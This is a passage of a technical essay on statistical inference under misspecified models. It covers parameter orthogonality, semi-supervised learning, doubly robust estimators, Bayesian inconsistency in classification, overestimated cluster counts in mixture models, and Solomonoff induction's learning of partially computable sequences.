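E[∂²ℓ/∂λ²] × E[∂ℓ/∂ψ] = E[∂²ℓ/∂ψ∂λ] × E[∂ℓ/∂λ]

at ψ* and every λ. Both slopes may now differ from zero, but they must balance so that one step of Newton's method, applied to the average log likelihood from (ψ*, λ), changes λ and leaves ψ where it is. The condition explains an earlier result of Cox and Wong on Poisson counts from treated and untreated patients in groups of unequal size. The analyst assumes that the groups' underlying rates follow a gamma distribution. The estimated treatment effect is consistent even if they do not, as long as some gamma distribution in the model has the correct average rate.

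Symmetry makes orthogonality easier to establish. Battey and Reid consider pairs of twins, one treated and one not, whose recovery times are exponentially distributed with rates γψ and γ/ψ. The number γ varies from pair to pair, perhaps for genetic reasons, and the analyst assumes that it follows a gamma distribution. Let ψ* be the true value of ψ. Multiplying the treated twin's time by ψ* and dividing the untreated twin's time by ψ* gives two times with the same distribution within each pair. Swapping these rescaled times leaves their joint distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of the log-likelihood's slope in ψ at ψ*, so the slope's average must be zero. This holds for any true distribution of γ, so the estimate of ψ is consistent even if the gamma assumption is wrong.

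Rewriting the rates as γθ and γ does not remove this protection if the analyst estimates both parameters of the gamma distribution. Battey and Reid remark that it does, but in their example the analyst estimates both. A rescaled gamma variable is still a gamma variable, so the two versions describe the same set of distributions, with θ = ψ², and maximum likelihood picks the same one from either. Orthogonality fails in the second version, but it is only a sufficient condition for the protection. The choice of version does matter if the analyst fixes the scale of the gamma distribution in advance, because the two versions then make different assumptions about the twins.

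An example with normal distributions shows how large the error can be. Suppose the untreated twins average 5 on some measurement and the treated twins average 7. The analyst assumes noise of variance 1 and a shared pair level with mean 0 and variance 1, so the assumed mean is badly wrong. If the model places the twins at equal distances above and below the pair level, the estimated effect is the average difference, 2. If it places the untreated twin at the pair level, the untreated average of 5 is treated as chance variation around 0. Half of the assumed variance comes from the shared pair level, so half of that 5 is also subtracted from the treated average, and the estimated effect is 7 − 2.5 = 4.5.

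Leaving out a relevant variable is a harder case. Battey and Reid show that in a linear regression with normal noise, the estimated effect is still correct if the omitted variable is uncorrelated with the included ones, but that in other regressions it typically is not. Suppose that in a logistic regression, treatment raises the log odds of recovery by 2, and an unrecorded trait, unrelated to treatment, raises them by 2 in half of the patients and lowers them by 2 in the rest. Untreated patients recover 50% of the time and treated patients 74% of the time, so a model without the trait estimates an effect of 1.05. This is a correct comparison of the two groups but only about half the effect on any individual patient.

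Even when a misspecified model still recovers the parameter of interest, it may misstate the estimate's uncertainty, so the sandwich variance is still generally necessary. The estimate can also become less precise. *Misspecified Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Non-Uniform Group Orbit Recovery*, a 2025 paper on recovering signals from transformed copies, gives an example in which observations are scattered around either θ or −θ. The learner assumes that the two are equally common when they are not. Its likelihood then depends only on the size of each observation, and the model has the correct distribution of sizes. The learner therefore recovers θ up to sign, but doesn't use the information in the observations' signs.

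### Learning the answer or learning everything

A classifier predicts a label y from features x. It can learn the conditional distribution of y given x, or it can learn the joint distribution of both and derive the conditional one. The joint log likelihood is

log p(x, y | θ) = log p(y | x, θ) + log p(x | θ)

Only the first term matters for classification. If the two terms have separate parameters, the factorization argument applies and both approaches learn the same classifier. In many models the terms share parameters, and a joint learner may then learn a worse classifier because this lets it describe the features better, much as the learner with the shared parameter q learned a less accurate copying rule.

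Unlabelled examples make the conflict worse because they contribute only to the second term. If a proportion s of the examples have labels, Cozman and Cohen's main theorem implies that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the θ that maximizes

s × E[log p(y | x, θ)] + E[log p(x | θ)]

If the model is correct, the same θ maximizes both terms, and extra data of either kind help. If it is wrong, different values of θ can maximize the two terms, and the estimate moves towards the value that maximizes the second term as s falls. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, had already shown that unlabelled data can raise the error rate even where more labelled data would lower it.

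Whether unlabelled data help or hurt depends on the error. In one of Cozman and Cohen's examples, a model wrongly treats two normally distributed features as independent within each class, although their correlation in one class is 0.8. The learner estimates only the class proportions, which set the position of a straight boundary. The best position gives an error rate of 6.98%, compared with 7.36% for labelled data and 8.14% for unlabelled data. If the correlation is −0.8, unlabelled data give a better boundary than labelled data. At −0.2, the best result comes from a mixture with about 8% of the examples labelled.

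These results hold in the limit of large samples. With few labels, the estimates vary so much from sample to sample that unlabelled data can help even though it biases them. On a standard set of census records, Cozman and Cohen found that adding unlabelled data helped a classifier trained on 30 labelled examples but hurt classifiers trained on many more.

Text classification gives some idea of this effect in real data. In another chapter of the same book, Nigam and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on Reuters news articles, using 50 labelled and 7,000 unlabelled articles for each of ten topics. The model used one distribution of words for the topic and one for all other articles. Adding the unlabelled articles lowered accuracy on seven of the ten topics. On corporate acquisitions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 81.3%, and solutions with higher likelihood had lower accuracy (correlation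 −0.99).

The researchers then allowed several word distributions for the other articles, which covered many subjects. With the best number of distributions for each trial, accuracy on acquisitions rose to 93.1%, and results on all ten topics were better than those of the original classifier trained on labels alone. But the researchers had used the test results to find that number, and when they chose it by cross-validation on the labelled articles, only six topics improved. Correcting the model can thus make the unlabelled data useful again, although an analyst with few labels may struggle to find the correction.

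A conditional learner avoids these problems because it does not model the features, and unlabelled examples have no effect on its likelihood. But it also learns nothing from those examples, even when a joint model would be correct. If its conditional model is wrong, its best fit still depends on which inputs are common, as with the straight line fitted to a curve.

### Fitting equations together or one at a time

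Econometricians face a similar choice with systems of equations, such as one for supply and one for demand. They can estimate all the equations jointly, by full-information maximum likelihood or three-stage least squares, or estimate each one separately, for example by two-stage least squares. Joint estimation is generally more precise if every equation is right, because the error terms of different equations tend to be correlated, so each carries information about the others. If one equation is wrong, the same correlations can bias the estimates of the others.

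A minimal system shows the trade-off. The first equation has an unknown average a, the second states that a related quantity averages 0, and the errors in both have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The joint estimate of a is

(average of the first quantity) − 0.8 × (average of the second)

If the second equation is right, joint estimation removes predictable noise and reduces the variance of the estimate by 64%. If the second quantity actually averages 1, the joint estimate of a is too low by 0.8, however much data the econometrician collects. Estimating the first equation alone is less precise, but the error in the second equation doesn't affect it. Jerry Hausman used this contrast in 1978 to test for misspecification. If every equation is right, the joint and separate estimates should differ only by sampling error, so a larger gap suggests that some equation is wrong. The test does not identify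 which one, and it has little power against errors that barely change the estimates.

### Estimators built to tolerate nuisance errors

Some estimators depart from the likelihood in order to protect one chosen quantity. Suppose researchers want the average outcome if every patient received a treatment. They have a model m(x) of the treated outcome for patients with characteristics x, and a model e(x) of the probability that such patients receive the treatment. For each patient they calculate

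m(x) + T × [y − m(x)] ÷ e(x)

where T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and then take the average. If m₀ and e₀ are the true functions and x includes everything that affects both treatment and outcome, the expected error is the average over patients of

[e₀(x)/e(x) − 1] × [m₀(x) − m(x)]

The product is zero if either model is right, so statisticians call the estimator doubly robust.

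In this example, half the patients have mild cases and half have severe ones. With treatment, the outcome averages 3 for mild cases and 1 for severe ones, so the correct answer is 2, the average if everyone were treated. Doctors treat 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones, so the treated patients average 2.6. The wrong outcome model predicts 2.6 for everyone, and the wrong treatment model gives everyone a 0.5 probability of being treated.

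| Estimated average outcome | Right treatment model | Wrong treatment model |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome model | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong outcome model | 2.0 | 2.6 |

When both models are wrong, the method does no better than the simple average of the treated patients, but when only the outcome model is wrong, the treatment model corrects the error completely. A Bayesian learner with separate parameters and independent priors for treatment and outcome cannot make that correction. By the factorization argument, what it learns about treatment has no effect on its beliefs about outcomes, which keeps errors in the treatment model from spreading but also prevents an accurate treatment model from fixing errors in the outcome model.

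Neyman orthogonality, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1959, applies more generally but protects only against small errors. An analyst often estimates a parameter θ by solving an equation E[u(θ, η)] = 0, where η is a nuisance parameter estimated beforehand. The function u is Neyman orthogonal if the derivative of this expectation with respect to η is zero at the true values. A small error in η then shifts the expectation at most roughly in proportion to the error's square. The product formula for the doubly robust estimator has the same property, since small errors in m and e enter only when multiplied together.

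Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner (2026), in *Orthogonal Moments in Likelihood Models*, make an equation orthogonal by subtracting the part of u that the slope of the log likelihood in η can predict. They estimate η on one part of the data and θ on another, so that the same noise does not affect both. The error in η then only needs to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 with 10,000 observations, compared with 0.01 for the usual n^(−1/2) rate. If the first q derivatives are zero, the requirement loosens to n^(−1/(2(q+1))), which is about 0.22 for the same number of observations when q is 2.

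These rates assume that the estimate of η converges to the true value. If the nuisance model is misspecified, the estimate converges to a wrong value, and first-order orthogonality reduces the resulting error in θ without removing it. Bonhomme and colleagues also describe full orthogonality, where the expected equation holds at the true θ for every value of η in the model. This protects θ much more, but informative equations with this property do not always exist, and each increase in orthogonality can remove information about θ.

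One of their examples is a Poisson model in which each person has a separate underlying rate. In a two-period version, a person's expected counts are r and rθ, where r varies freely between people and θ is the effect of interest. The equation

E[y₂ − θ × y₁] = 0

holds at the true θ whatever each person's r is. The estimate of θ is simply the total count in the second period divided by the total in the first. Since the equation uses only the means, it also remains valid if the counts are not Poisson at all.

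## Proofs that more data need not repair the damage

When the pseudo-true parameter is wrong about the quantity of interest, more data can't help. Grünwald and Langford proved in 2004 that even when it is right, the learner may never reach it, however much data it gets. In their classification problem, the hypothesis closest to the truth contains the best classifier and may have a large prior weight, yet the learner prefers a worse classifier at every large sample size.

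### One good classifier and infinitely many bad ones

The task is to predict a label, 0 or 1, from an endless list of binary features. Each classifier reads one feature and predicts that the label equals it. A fair coin determines the label, and a biased coin determines whether the example is easy or hard. On easy examples, every feature equals the label. On hard examples, feature 0 still equals the label more often than not, but features 1, 2, 3 and so on are separate fair coin tosses unrelated to the label.

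Suppose that 60% of examples are hard and that feature 0 is wrong on a third of those. Classifier 0 then has an error rate μ of 20%. Every other classifier is wrong on half of the hard examples, so its error rate μ′ is 30%.

The learner gives each classifier its own error rate θ, the same for every input, so that Bayes' rule can score the classifiers. The hypothesis closest to the truth pairs classifier 0 with θ = 0.2. No possible classifier could do better than classifier 0 here, and its average error rate is indeed 20%. The hypothesis is wrong only in assuming that errors are equally likely on every input, when they all fall on hard examples.

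### The proof as a count of bits

Under Bayes' rule, the cost of a hypothesis is the log loss on the labels plus minus the logarithm of its prior weight, and the hypothesis with the lowest total has the highest posterior weight. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction e of m examples, its log loss is lowest when θ = e, and is then mH(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e)

After 1,000 examples, classifier 0 has made about 200 errors. H(0.2) is 0.722, so its log loss is about 722 bits.

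The sample contains about 600 hard examples. Each bad classifier has only a 2^−600 chance of being right on all of them, but there are infinitely many bad classifiers, so one of them, somewhere around number 2^600 in the list, is right on all 600. It is also right on all the easy examples, so with θ = 0 its log loss is zero. Its only penalty comes from its low prior weight. Under the theorem's assumptions, the weight of classifier k falls only slightly faster than 1/k, so this penalty is about 600 bits.

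The lucky classifier therefore beats the good one by about 122 bits. With one of the priors that Grünwald and Langford suggest and an even prior on θ, smaller terms add about 28 bits to the lucky classifier's total and 5 to the good one's, which reduces the margin to about 100 bits.

The lucky classifier is wrong on 30% of new examples, although the learner predicts almost no errors. After another 1,000 examples, the learner will have dropped it, but by then another classifier, around number 2^1200, will have been right on all 2,000 examples. That classifier needs about 1,200 bits, compared with 1,444 for classifier 0. In general, the bad classifier needs about 2μ′m bits and the good one about H(μ)m. Both grow in proportion to the data, so if 2μ′ is less than H(μ), the good classifier always needs more bits, however much data there is.

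### How bad it can get

The theorem covers every μ between 0 and 0.5 and every μ′ from μ up to, but not including, H(μ)/2. For each such pair, there is a problem in which the most probable classifier has error rate μ′ with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow. The gap between μ′ and μ can be largest at μ = 0.2, where it comes arbitrarily close to 0.161, so the learner has an error rate of about 36% when a classifier with a 20% error rate is available. The same result holds for a common version of the minimum description length method, which picks the classifier that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the labels.

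A full Bayesian learner lets all the classifiers vote, weighted by their posterior probabilities, which makes it harder to analyse than a learner that picks one. The 2004 paper stated the same gap for this learner but omitted details of the proof. In the 2007 journal version, Grünwald and Langford proved a gap of up to 0.0586 and wrote that they strongly suspected the larger gap from 2004 also holds. This proof also requires a prior that rules out error rates of 50% or more.

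It uses a modified problem in which every classifier, including the good one, guesses at random on hard examples, and the bad classifiers all make the same mistakes on a few easy ones. Suppose that 40% of examples are hard and that the shared mistakes affect another 5%. After 1,000 examples, some bad classifier has been right on all 400 hard ones and wrong on about 50 easy ones. Its total cost is

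400 + 1,000 × H(0.05) ≈ 686 bits

This is still less than the good classifier's 722. The bad classifiers now have nearly all the weight, and voting can't correct mistakes they all make together, so the learner's error rate is at least 25%.

The full Bayesian learner's error rate also has a limit. Whenever it predicts the wrong label, it has given the right label a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss on that example is at least 1 bit. But its total log loss over m examples can exceed H(μ)m only by an amount that becomes negligible per example. In the long run, it therefore averages at most H(μ) mistakes per example. At μ = 0.2 this limit is 0.72, which is uninformative because it is worse than guessing. At μ = 0.01 it is 0.081, while the proof for the most probable classifier allows error rates of up to 0.040, four times the best available rate.

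### How much depends on the prior

The proof needs a prior that falls slowly along the list of classifiers. If the weights fall like 1/k^d, with d above 1, the proof requires the learner's bad error rate to be below H(μ)/(2d). With d = 2, the proof no longer works at μ = 0.2, but it does at μ = 0.05, where the learner's error rate can be about 7%. For any d, it works if μ is small enough. It fails if the weight halves from each classifier to the next, because classifier number 2^600 would then take about 2^600 bits to encode.

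The prior weight of the good classifier hardly matters, as long as it is less than 1. Giving it 99% would add only about 7 bits to the code length of each bad classifier. Grünwald and Langford also show that the learner can fail with a prior that is, in their words, "objectively correct". Someone could draw the best classifier at random from the prior and build the problem around it, and the learner would still choose a worse one. The fault therefore lies in the assumption of a uniform error rate, although the prior determines whether this fault does lasting harm. If the assumption were true, the posterior would converge on the good classifier from any positive prior weight.

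A different method succeeds with the same prior and the same data. It is based on the Occam's razor bound, which Blumer and colleagues published in 1987, and it picks the classifier with the lowest value of

(error rate on the sample) + √[(ln(1/prior weight) + ln m) ÷ 2m]

Grünwald and Langford prove that, for every classification problem and every prior that gives each classifier some weight, the error rate of the chosen classifier approaches the best available. After 1,000 examples, a good classifier with a prior weight of 1/2 scores about 0.26, which is its error rate of 0.20 on the sample plus a penalty of 0.06 based on its prior weight. The lucky classifier makes no errors on the sample, but its prior weight corresponds to 600 bits, which adds a penalty of about 0.46, so the method rejects it. The bound makes no assumption about which inputs cause errors.

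Bayes' rule eventually finds the best classifier if the learner considers only finitely many, or an infinite set that is not too flexible. Grünwald and Langford's analysis implies that, with n classifiers, Bayes' rule does worse than the Occam's razor method while the number of examples is below log n. For a million classifiers, that is only about 20 examples, so the theorem is most relevant to models whose number of hypotheses keeps growing with the data.

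They also concede that Bayesian statisticians have rarely applied this conversion to classifiers that output only 0 or 1. The conversion is more common for classifiers with real-valued outputs, such as neural networks, but the 2004 paper left open whether the theorem extends to them. With decision trees, statisticians usually allow a separate error rate in each leaf, which avoids the misspecification but requires a much larger model.

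### Good forecasts from bad hypotheses

The bad classifiers gain weight because they forecast well as a group. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to a large number of them, each with θ = 0.01. On easy examples they are all right. On hard examples they split almost evenly, so the averaged forecast is close to 1/2. The average is therefore confident on easy examples and unsure on hard ones, which no single hypothesis in the model can be. The table uses the original problem, with error rates of 20% and 30%.

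| Forecast | Log loss per example, in bits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Good classifier, θ = 0.2 | 0.72 | 20% |
| One bad classifier, θ = 0.01 | 2.00 | 30% |
| Even mixture of many bad classifiers, θ = 0.01 | 0.61 | 30% |
| True distribution | 0.55 | 20% |

Each bad hypothesis alone forecasts worse than a fair coin, which would lose 1 bit per example. Their mixture has a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, but it classifies no better than its members. When θ is close to zero, the mixture loses about 2μ′ bits per example. The theorem's condition, 2μ′ < H(μ), is therefore also the condition for the mixture to beat the good classifier in log loss.

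In the 2017 version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad if some mixture of the model's distributions has a smaller KL divergence from the truth than any single one, and benign otherwise. The model can be pictured as a horseshoe-shaped curve on which each point is a distribution. Mixtures of these distributions fill in the space between the arms, forming the model's convex hull. If the truth lies between the arms, some mixture is closer to it than any point on the curve, so the misspecification is bad. The misspecification is benign if the truth lies beyond the outside of the bend, because the closest point of the hull is then on the curve itself.

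A model that contains all its mixtures is convex and can only be misspecified in the benign way. Ordinary regression models are not convex, even though the average of two straight lines is another straight line. The average of two normal distributions centred on different lines can have two peaks, while every distribution in the model has only one.

Adding all the mixtures to the model would work very well in the classification example. A mixture with a third of its weight on the good classifier and the rest spread over many bad ones, all with θ = 0, can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution. But Grünwald and Langford warn that in other problems the mixture closest to the truth may classify worse than the best of the original classifiers. The learner would still converge to that mixture, because it has lower log loss.

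### What Bayes' rule still guarantees

Even under bad misspecification, a Bayesian learner's forecasts have a good total log loss. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution P*, and let P̃ be the closest distribution to it in the model. Write Fᵢ for the learner's forecast of observation i, based on the earlier observations. A result that Grünwald and van Ommen credit essentially to Andrew Barron, from 1998, limits the average excess loss over n observations:

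(1/n) × Σ E[KL(P*, Fᵢ) − KL(P*, P̃)] ≤ a small term

The small term depends on how much prior weight lies close to P̃. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, it is of order (log n)/n. The bound holds under almost no assumptions about the model. For a countable model, it follows because a low prior weight W can add at most −log W to the total loss.

But Barron's bound limits only an average of differences. The forecasts can satisfy it by approaching P̃, or because many of the differences are negative, which happens when the learner's mixtures are closer to the truth than P̃ is. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that a posterior can fail to concentrate near P̃ only in the second case, provided the prior puts enough weight near P̃ and the observations are independent draws from one source. Bad misspecification is therefore necessary for this kind of failure.

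Hypercompression means that the learner's total log loss on the actual data is lower than that of P̃. The name comes from data compression, since the learner's forecasts then give a shorter code for the data than the best single distribution does. This is very unlikely if P̃ is the true distribution. In that case, the ratio of the probability a rival assigns to the data to the probability P̃ assigns has an expected value of at most 1, so the chance that the rival's log loss is lower by K bits or more is at most 2^−K. In the classification example, the learner's total log loss after 1,000 examples is at most about 630 bits, compared with about 722 for the good classifier with θ = 0.2. If the latter were the true distribution, a difference of 90 bits or more would have a probability of at most 2^−90. Hypercompression is therefore strong evidence of misspecification, and Grünwald and van Ommen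 also measured it in their regression simulations.

As in regression, a low log loss guarantees good predictions only for single hypotheses. For any one classifier, the lowest achievable log loss is the binary entropy H of its error rate, so the hypothesis with the lowest loss has the best classifier and assigns it the correct error rate. But the learner's averaged forecasts have a lower log loss than every hypothesis in the model even though the learner classifies badly, so an analyst who checks only that loss would miss the problem.

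### Clusters that multiply with the data

More data can also make matters worse when the misspecification is benign. Scientists often use finite mixture models to estimate how many groups a data set contains, such as types of cell or genetic populations. Each hypothesis describes the data as a mixture of components, one for each group, usually with normal distributions. The set of all finite mixtures of normal distributions is convex, so averaging over hypotheses cannot take the learner outside the model.

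If the components have the assumed shape, the posterior on the number of components converges to the true number under mild conditions. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components*, warned that if the shape is wrong, the inferred number can "depend strongly on n", the sample size, and should grow without limit as n increases. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved this for a prior that allows any number of components and data drawn independently from a distribution that is not a finite mixture of the assumed shapes. As the data grow, the posterior probability of every particular number of components goes to zero.

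Their theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the prior gives some weight to mixtures arbitrarily close to the truth in KL divergence, so the model can approximate the truth as closely as one likes but never match it. The second concerns the family of component shapes:

- Small changes in a component's parameters make only small changes in its distribution.
- Two different finite mixtures never produce the same distribution.
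- If a component's parameters run off towards the edge of their range, its distribution becomes either infinitely flat or infinitely concentrated.

Normal distributions with unknown means and covariances meet all three conditions.

The posterior concentrates on distributions ever closer to the truth, but for any number k, mixtures of at most k components cannot come arbitrarily close to it. If a sequence of such mixtures did, their parameters would either converge or approach the edge of the parameter space. If they converged, the limit would be a mixture of at most k components that equals the truth, which the theorem rules out. If they approached the edge, the mixtures would become too flat or too concentrated to approximate the truth. The learner must therefore eventually use more than k components, whatever k is.

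The number of components a learner chooses depends on the sample size, as a rough count of bits shows. An extra one-dimensional normal component has a mean, a variance and a weight, which together take about 1.5 log₂ n bits to describe for n observations. Suppose the component improves the fit to a slightly non-normal cluster by 0.001 bits per observation. With 1,000 observations, the total improvement is 1 bit, less than the roughly 15 needed to describe the component, so the learner leaves it out. With 100,000 observations, the improvement is 100 bits and the description needs only about 25, so the learner adds the component, which improves the forecasts but does not correspond to a real group.

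Cai and colleagues simulated this with samples of 50 to 10,000 observations. When the true components were normal, the posterior concentrated on the right number of components, either one or two. When they had Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the number kept growing as the sample grew. It also grew when 99% of the data came from two normal components and only 1% from a Laplace distribution. Setting a maximum number of components does not solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the maximum. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns unlimited data, and that estimates from a fixed sample may still be useful if analysts account for its size.

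Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, examined how serious the problem is at realistic sample sizes. They generated 50 data sets of 10,000 points, each with four normal clusters. In one cluster the two measurements were correlated, but the model assumed no correlation within any cluster. When they condensed each posterior into a single representative grouping, their most consistent method usually found seven clusters. In an example they plotted, the three extra clusters arose because the model used four components to cover the correlated one. The same assumption roughly doubled the estimated number of clusters in gene-expression data from about 3,000 cells.

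Chaumeny and colleagues conclude that the overestimate can be large but that the results are often still interpretable, because a misspecified model seems mostly to split real clusters into pieces. An analyst may therefore be able to merge the pieces to find which observations belong together, but the raw number of clusters remains unreliable. The researchers tested only models with overly restricted normal components, so components from another family might behave differently.

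## Predicting the regular part of a sequence whose rest cannot be modelled

Enlarging a model does not always remove misspecification. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, uses a model that contains every computable hypothesis, but even this model is misspecified when part of the data follows no computable rule. A learner that uses it may or may not still find the part that does follow one.

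### A learner with every computable hypothesis

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) begins with a simple version of the idea, in which a learner gives positive prior weight to every computable probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits. This is possible because there are only countably many computer programs. If one of these distributions produces the data, the learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. On any sequence, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of a distribution with prior weight W by at most −log W.

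No algorithm can list exactly these distributions, because some programs stop producing output at some point and no general method detects them all in advance. Solomonoff's predictor, usually written M, keeps the defective programs. M(x) is the probability that a universal computer, fed random coin tosses as its program, produces output that begins with the string x. Some programs produce x and then nothing more, so M(x) is larger than M(x0) + M(x1). The plain forecast for a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x), which leaves some probability for the sequence to end. The normalized forecast removes that possibility:

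M(x1) ÷ [M(x0) + M(x1)]

Neither version can run on a real computer. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor considers no more than 50% likely. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

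In return, M's total error is bounded whenever a program produces the sequence. If the program is k bits long, M's errors (1 minus the probability it gave to the bit that came next) add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant over the whole infinite sequence. For a 100-bit program, that is about 69 plus the constant.

### When only every second bit follows a rule

Suppose the second bit of each pair repeats the first, but the first bits follow no computable rule. Marcus Hutter asked in 2004 whether Solomonoff induction would learn the repetition.

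If the first bits come from a fair coin, M learns to predict the second bits, because a fair coin combined with copying is a computable distribution and the standard guarantee applies. The problem is harder when M can partly predict the first bits but no computable distribution describes them. The hypothesis that the first bits are fair and the second bits copy them loses exactly 1 bit per pair, so after n pairs M has lost at most n bits plus a constant. But this bound allows good forecasts of the first bits to offset bad forecasts of the second. If M loses only 0.9 bits on each first bit, it could lose another 0.1 on every second bit forever and still satisfy the bound.

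*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that the normalized predictor does learn the repetition. The theorem covers any computable rule that, at each point in the sequence, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions and all are correct, the normalized probability of the predicted bit tends to 1. The infra-Bayesianism essay's sequence, in which every fourth bit is always the same, is one such case.

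The proof compares two groups of programs that reproduce the sequence so far. Programs in the first group then break the rule. Because the rule is computable, an observer can stop each of these programs at its first violation, so the violation marks the end of a particular finite string. Their combined weight is therefore at most about 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints that string and halts. Programs in the second group may continue the sequence, so they don't have to specify where the string ends. As the string grows, having to specify its end lowers the first group's weight more and more relative to the second's, and the rule-breakers' share of the weight tends to zero.

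Lattimore and colleagues took this last step from an unpublished proof by four other mathematicians. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could not find a public version of that proof, but a result in their paper, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, implies the step.

### A sequence built against the predictor's own forecasts

The plain predictor can fail to learn the same rule. Lattimore and colleagues show this with a sequence whose free bits depend on M itself. M is not computable, but a program can approximate it from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those whose output begins with a given string.

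The procedure for building the sequence starts with a number n and the empty string. Whenever the approximation shows that M gives one of the two possible continuations a probability above 2^−n, the procedure appends the other bit. Each step discards more than 2^−n of probability, so the procedure adds fewer than 2^n bits before it stops at a final string z. Neither continuation of z has a probability above 2^−n, but z itself is far more probable, because a short program can generate it from n, and n takes only about 2 log n bits to describe. M(z) is therefore at least a constant times 1/n². With n = 20, and ignoring the constant, z has a probability of 1 in 400, while its two continuations together have at most 1 in 524,000. Given z, M therefore assigns almost all of its probability to the sequence ending there.

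Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings, with n growing fast enough that each new string outweighs the ones before it, and then write every bit twice. At infinitely many places, M assigns a substantial probability to the sequence ending halfway through a pair, so the probability it assigns to the correct second bit does not converge to 1.

This failure is milder than it may seem, because M assigns the missing probability to the sequence ending, and the probability of the wrong bit still tends to zero. Someone who always bet on the likelier bit would eventually stop making mistakes on the second bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov add that the counterexample depends on how M is defined, and they think it holds for some optimal mixtures of this kind but not others.

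### Errors that vanish slowly

The 2011 theorem does not give a rate of convergence, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov do. Let eᵢ be the normalized probability of the wrong second bit in pair i. They prove that for some sequences of first bits, the sum e₁ + e₂ + … is infinite, and that for infinitely many N, the sum over the first N bits is at least a constant times log N ÷ log log N. For any power γ > 1, however, the sum of the eᵢ^γ is always finite.

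If the error on the i-th pair is 1/i, the sum of the errors is about 14.4 after a million pairs and still growing, while the sum of their squares never exceeds 1.65. A finite sum of squares also limits the number of large errors. If the squares add up to S, at most 100 × S errors exceed 0.1.

The bounds depend on the length k of the program that checks the rule. In the table, constants multiply the expressions in the last column, and γ is greater than 1.

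| What the learner predicts | Sum of errors | Sum of errors raised to the power γ |
|---|---|---|
| A computable sequence | At most k ln 2 + constant | Same bound |
| Bits fixed by a general computable rule | Can be infinite | k^(2γ) × 2^(γk) |
| Labels from a classifier with a time limit | Can be infinite | k^(1+γ) × (log k)^(2γ) |
| The same labels, with inputs taken as given | At most k ln 2 + constant | Same bound |

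For general rules, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the program. With γ = 2, doubling the length from 100 to 200 bits multiplies the bound by more than 10^61. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds.

They do have a bound for classification, where the sequence alternates between inputs and their labels. In their example, a classifier separates black-and-white films from colour ones. The classifier may be simple, but any realistic distribution over film files would be very complex, so a bound that depended on both would be of little use. Their bound depends only on the classifier and holds for any inputs. Doubling the classifier's complexity from 100 to 200 bits multiplies the bound by about 14 when γ = 2.

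Classifiers are easier to learn than general rules, which can also disagree about which bits they fix, because classifiers all make predictions at the same places. The proof uses an idea from the halving algorithm, which predicts each label by a majority vote of the remaining classifiers. Whenever the true classifier is in the minority, it belongs to a group at most half as large as before. With fewer than 2^k classifiers, this can happen at most k − 1 times, so the proof only has to cover k groups of classifiers instead of 2^k separate ones.

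The sum of the errors can still be infinite, even for a classifier that labels everything 0. A conditional version of the predictor removes this problem by taking each input as given. It assigns no probability to the input, so only the losses on labels affect the weights. Conditional learners have the same advantage over joint ones when the features are hard to model.

### The game behind the proofs

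Bauwens and Kuznetsov derive their bounds from a game between two players, Alice and Bob, adapting earlier work by Mikhail Andreev and Akim Kumok. The board is the tree of all binary strings, with 0 and 1 branching from the root, 00 and 01 branching from 0, and so on. Bob sends up to one unit of flow down from the root, and B(x) is the amount that reaches x. Alice places weights w(x) on strings, with a total of at most 1. They take turns, and neither can ever reduce an amount. Alice wins if, along some path, the ratios

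w(x) ÷ B(x)

add up to more than an agreed limit.

Alice's weight on x represents the probability that the sequence continues through x and then breaks the rule. Her weights never decrease, because approximations of M only grow as more programs produce output. Bob's flow represents a hypothesis that obeys the rule. If Bob has a computable winning strategy, his hypothesis belongs to M's model, so M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Bob does, which limits M's errors. To prove that errors can be large, Bauwens and Kuznetsov reverse the roles and use M to supply Bob's moves against a computable strategy for Alice.

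With a limit of 1, Alice can win in two moves. She first puts 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on 00. To survive, Bob needs

(1/4) ÷ B(0) + (1/4) ÷ B(00) ≤ 1

Bob could send 3/4 to string 0 and 3/8 on to 00. But then he has at most 1/4 left for string 1, so Alice puts her remaining 1/2 there and gets a ratio of at least 2. She wins in the same way whenever B(0) is above 1/2. His only other option is to send exactly 1/2 to 0 and all of it on to 00. Alice then puts her remaining 1/2 on 01. Even if Bob sends everything he has left to 01, the ratios on that path are 1/4 at string 0 and 1 at string 01, which add up to 5/4.

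Bob loses because he must commit his flow before he knows where Alice will go next. If he knew all her moves in advance, he could keep the sum at 1 or below. Alice can push the sum above any limit by nesting this trap inside larger versions of itself.

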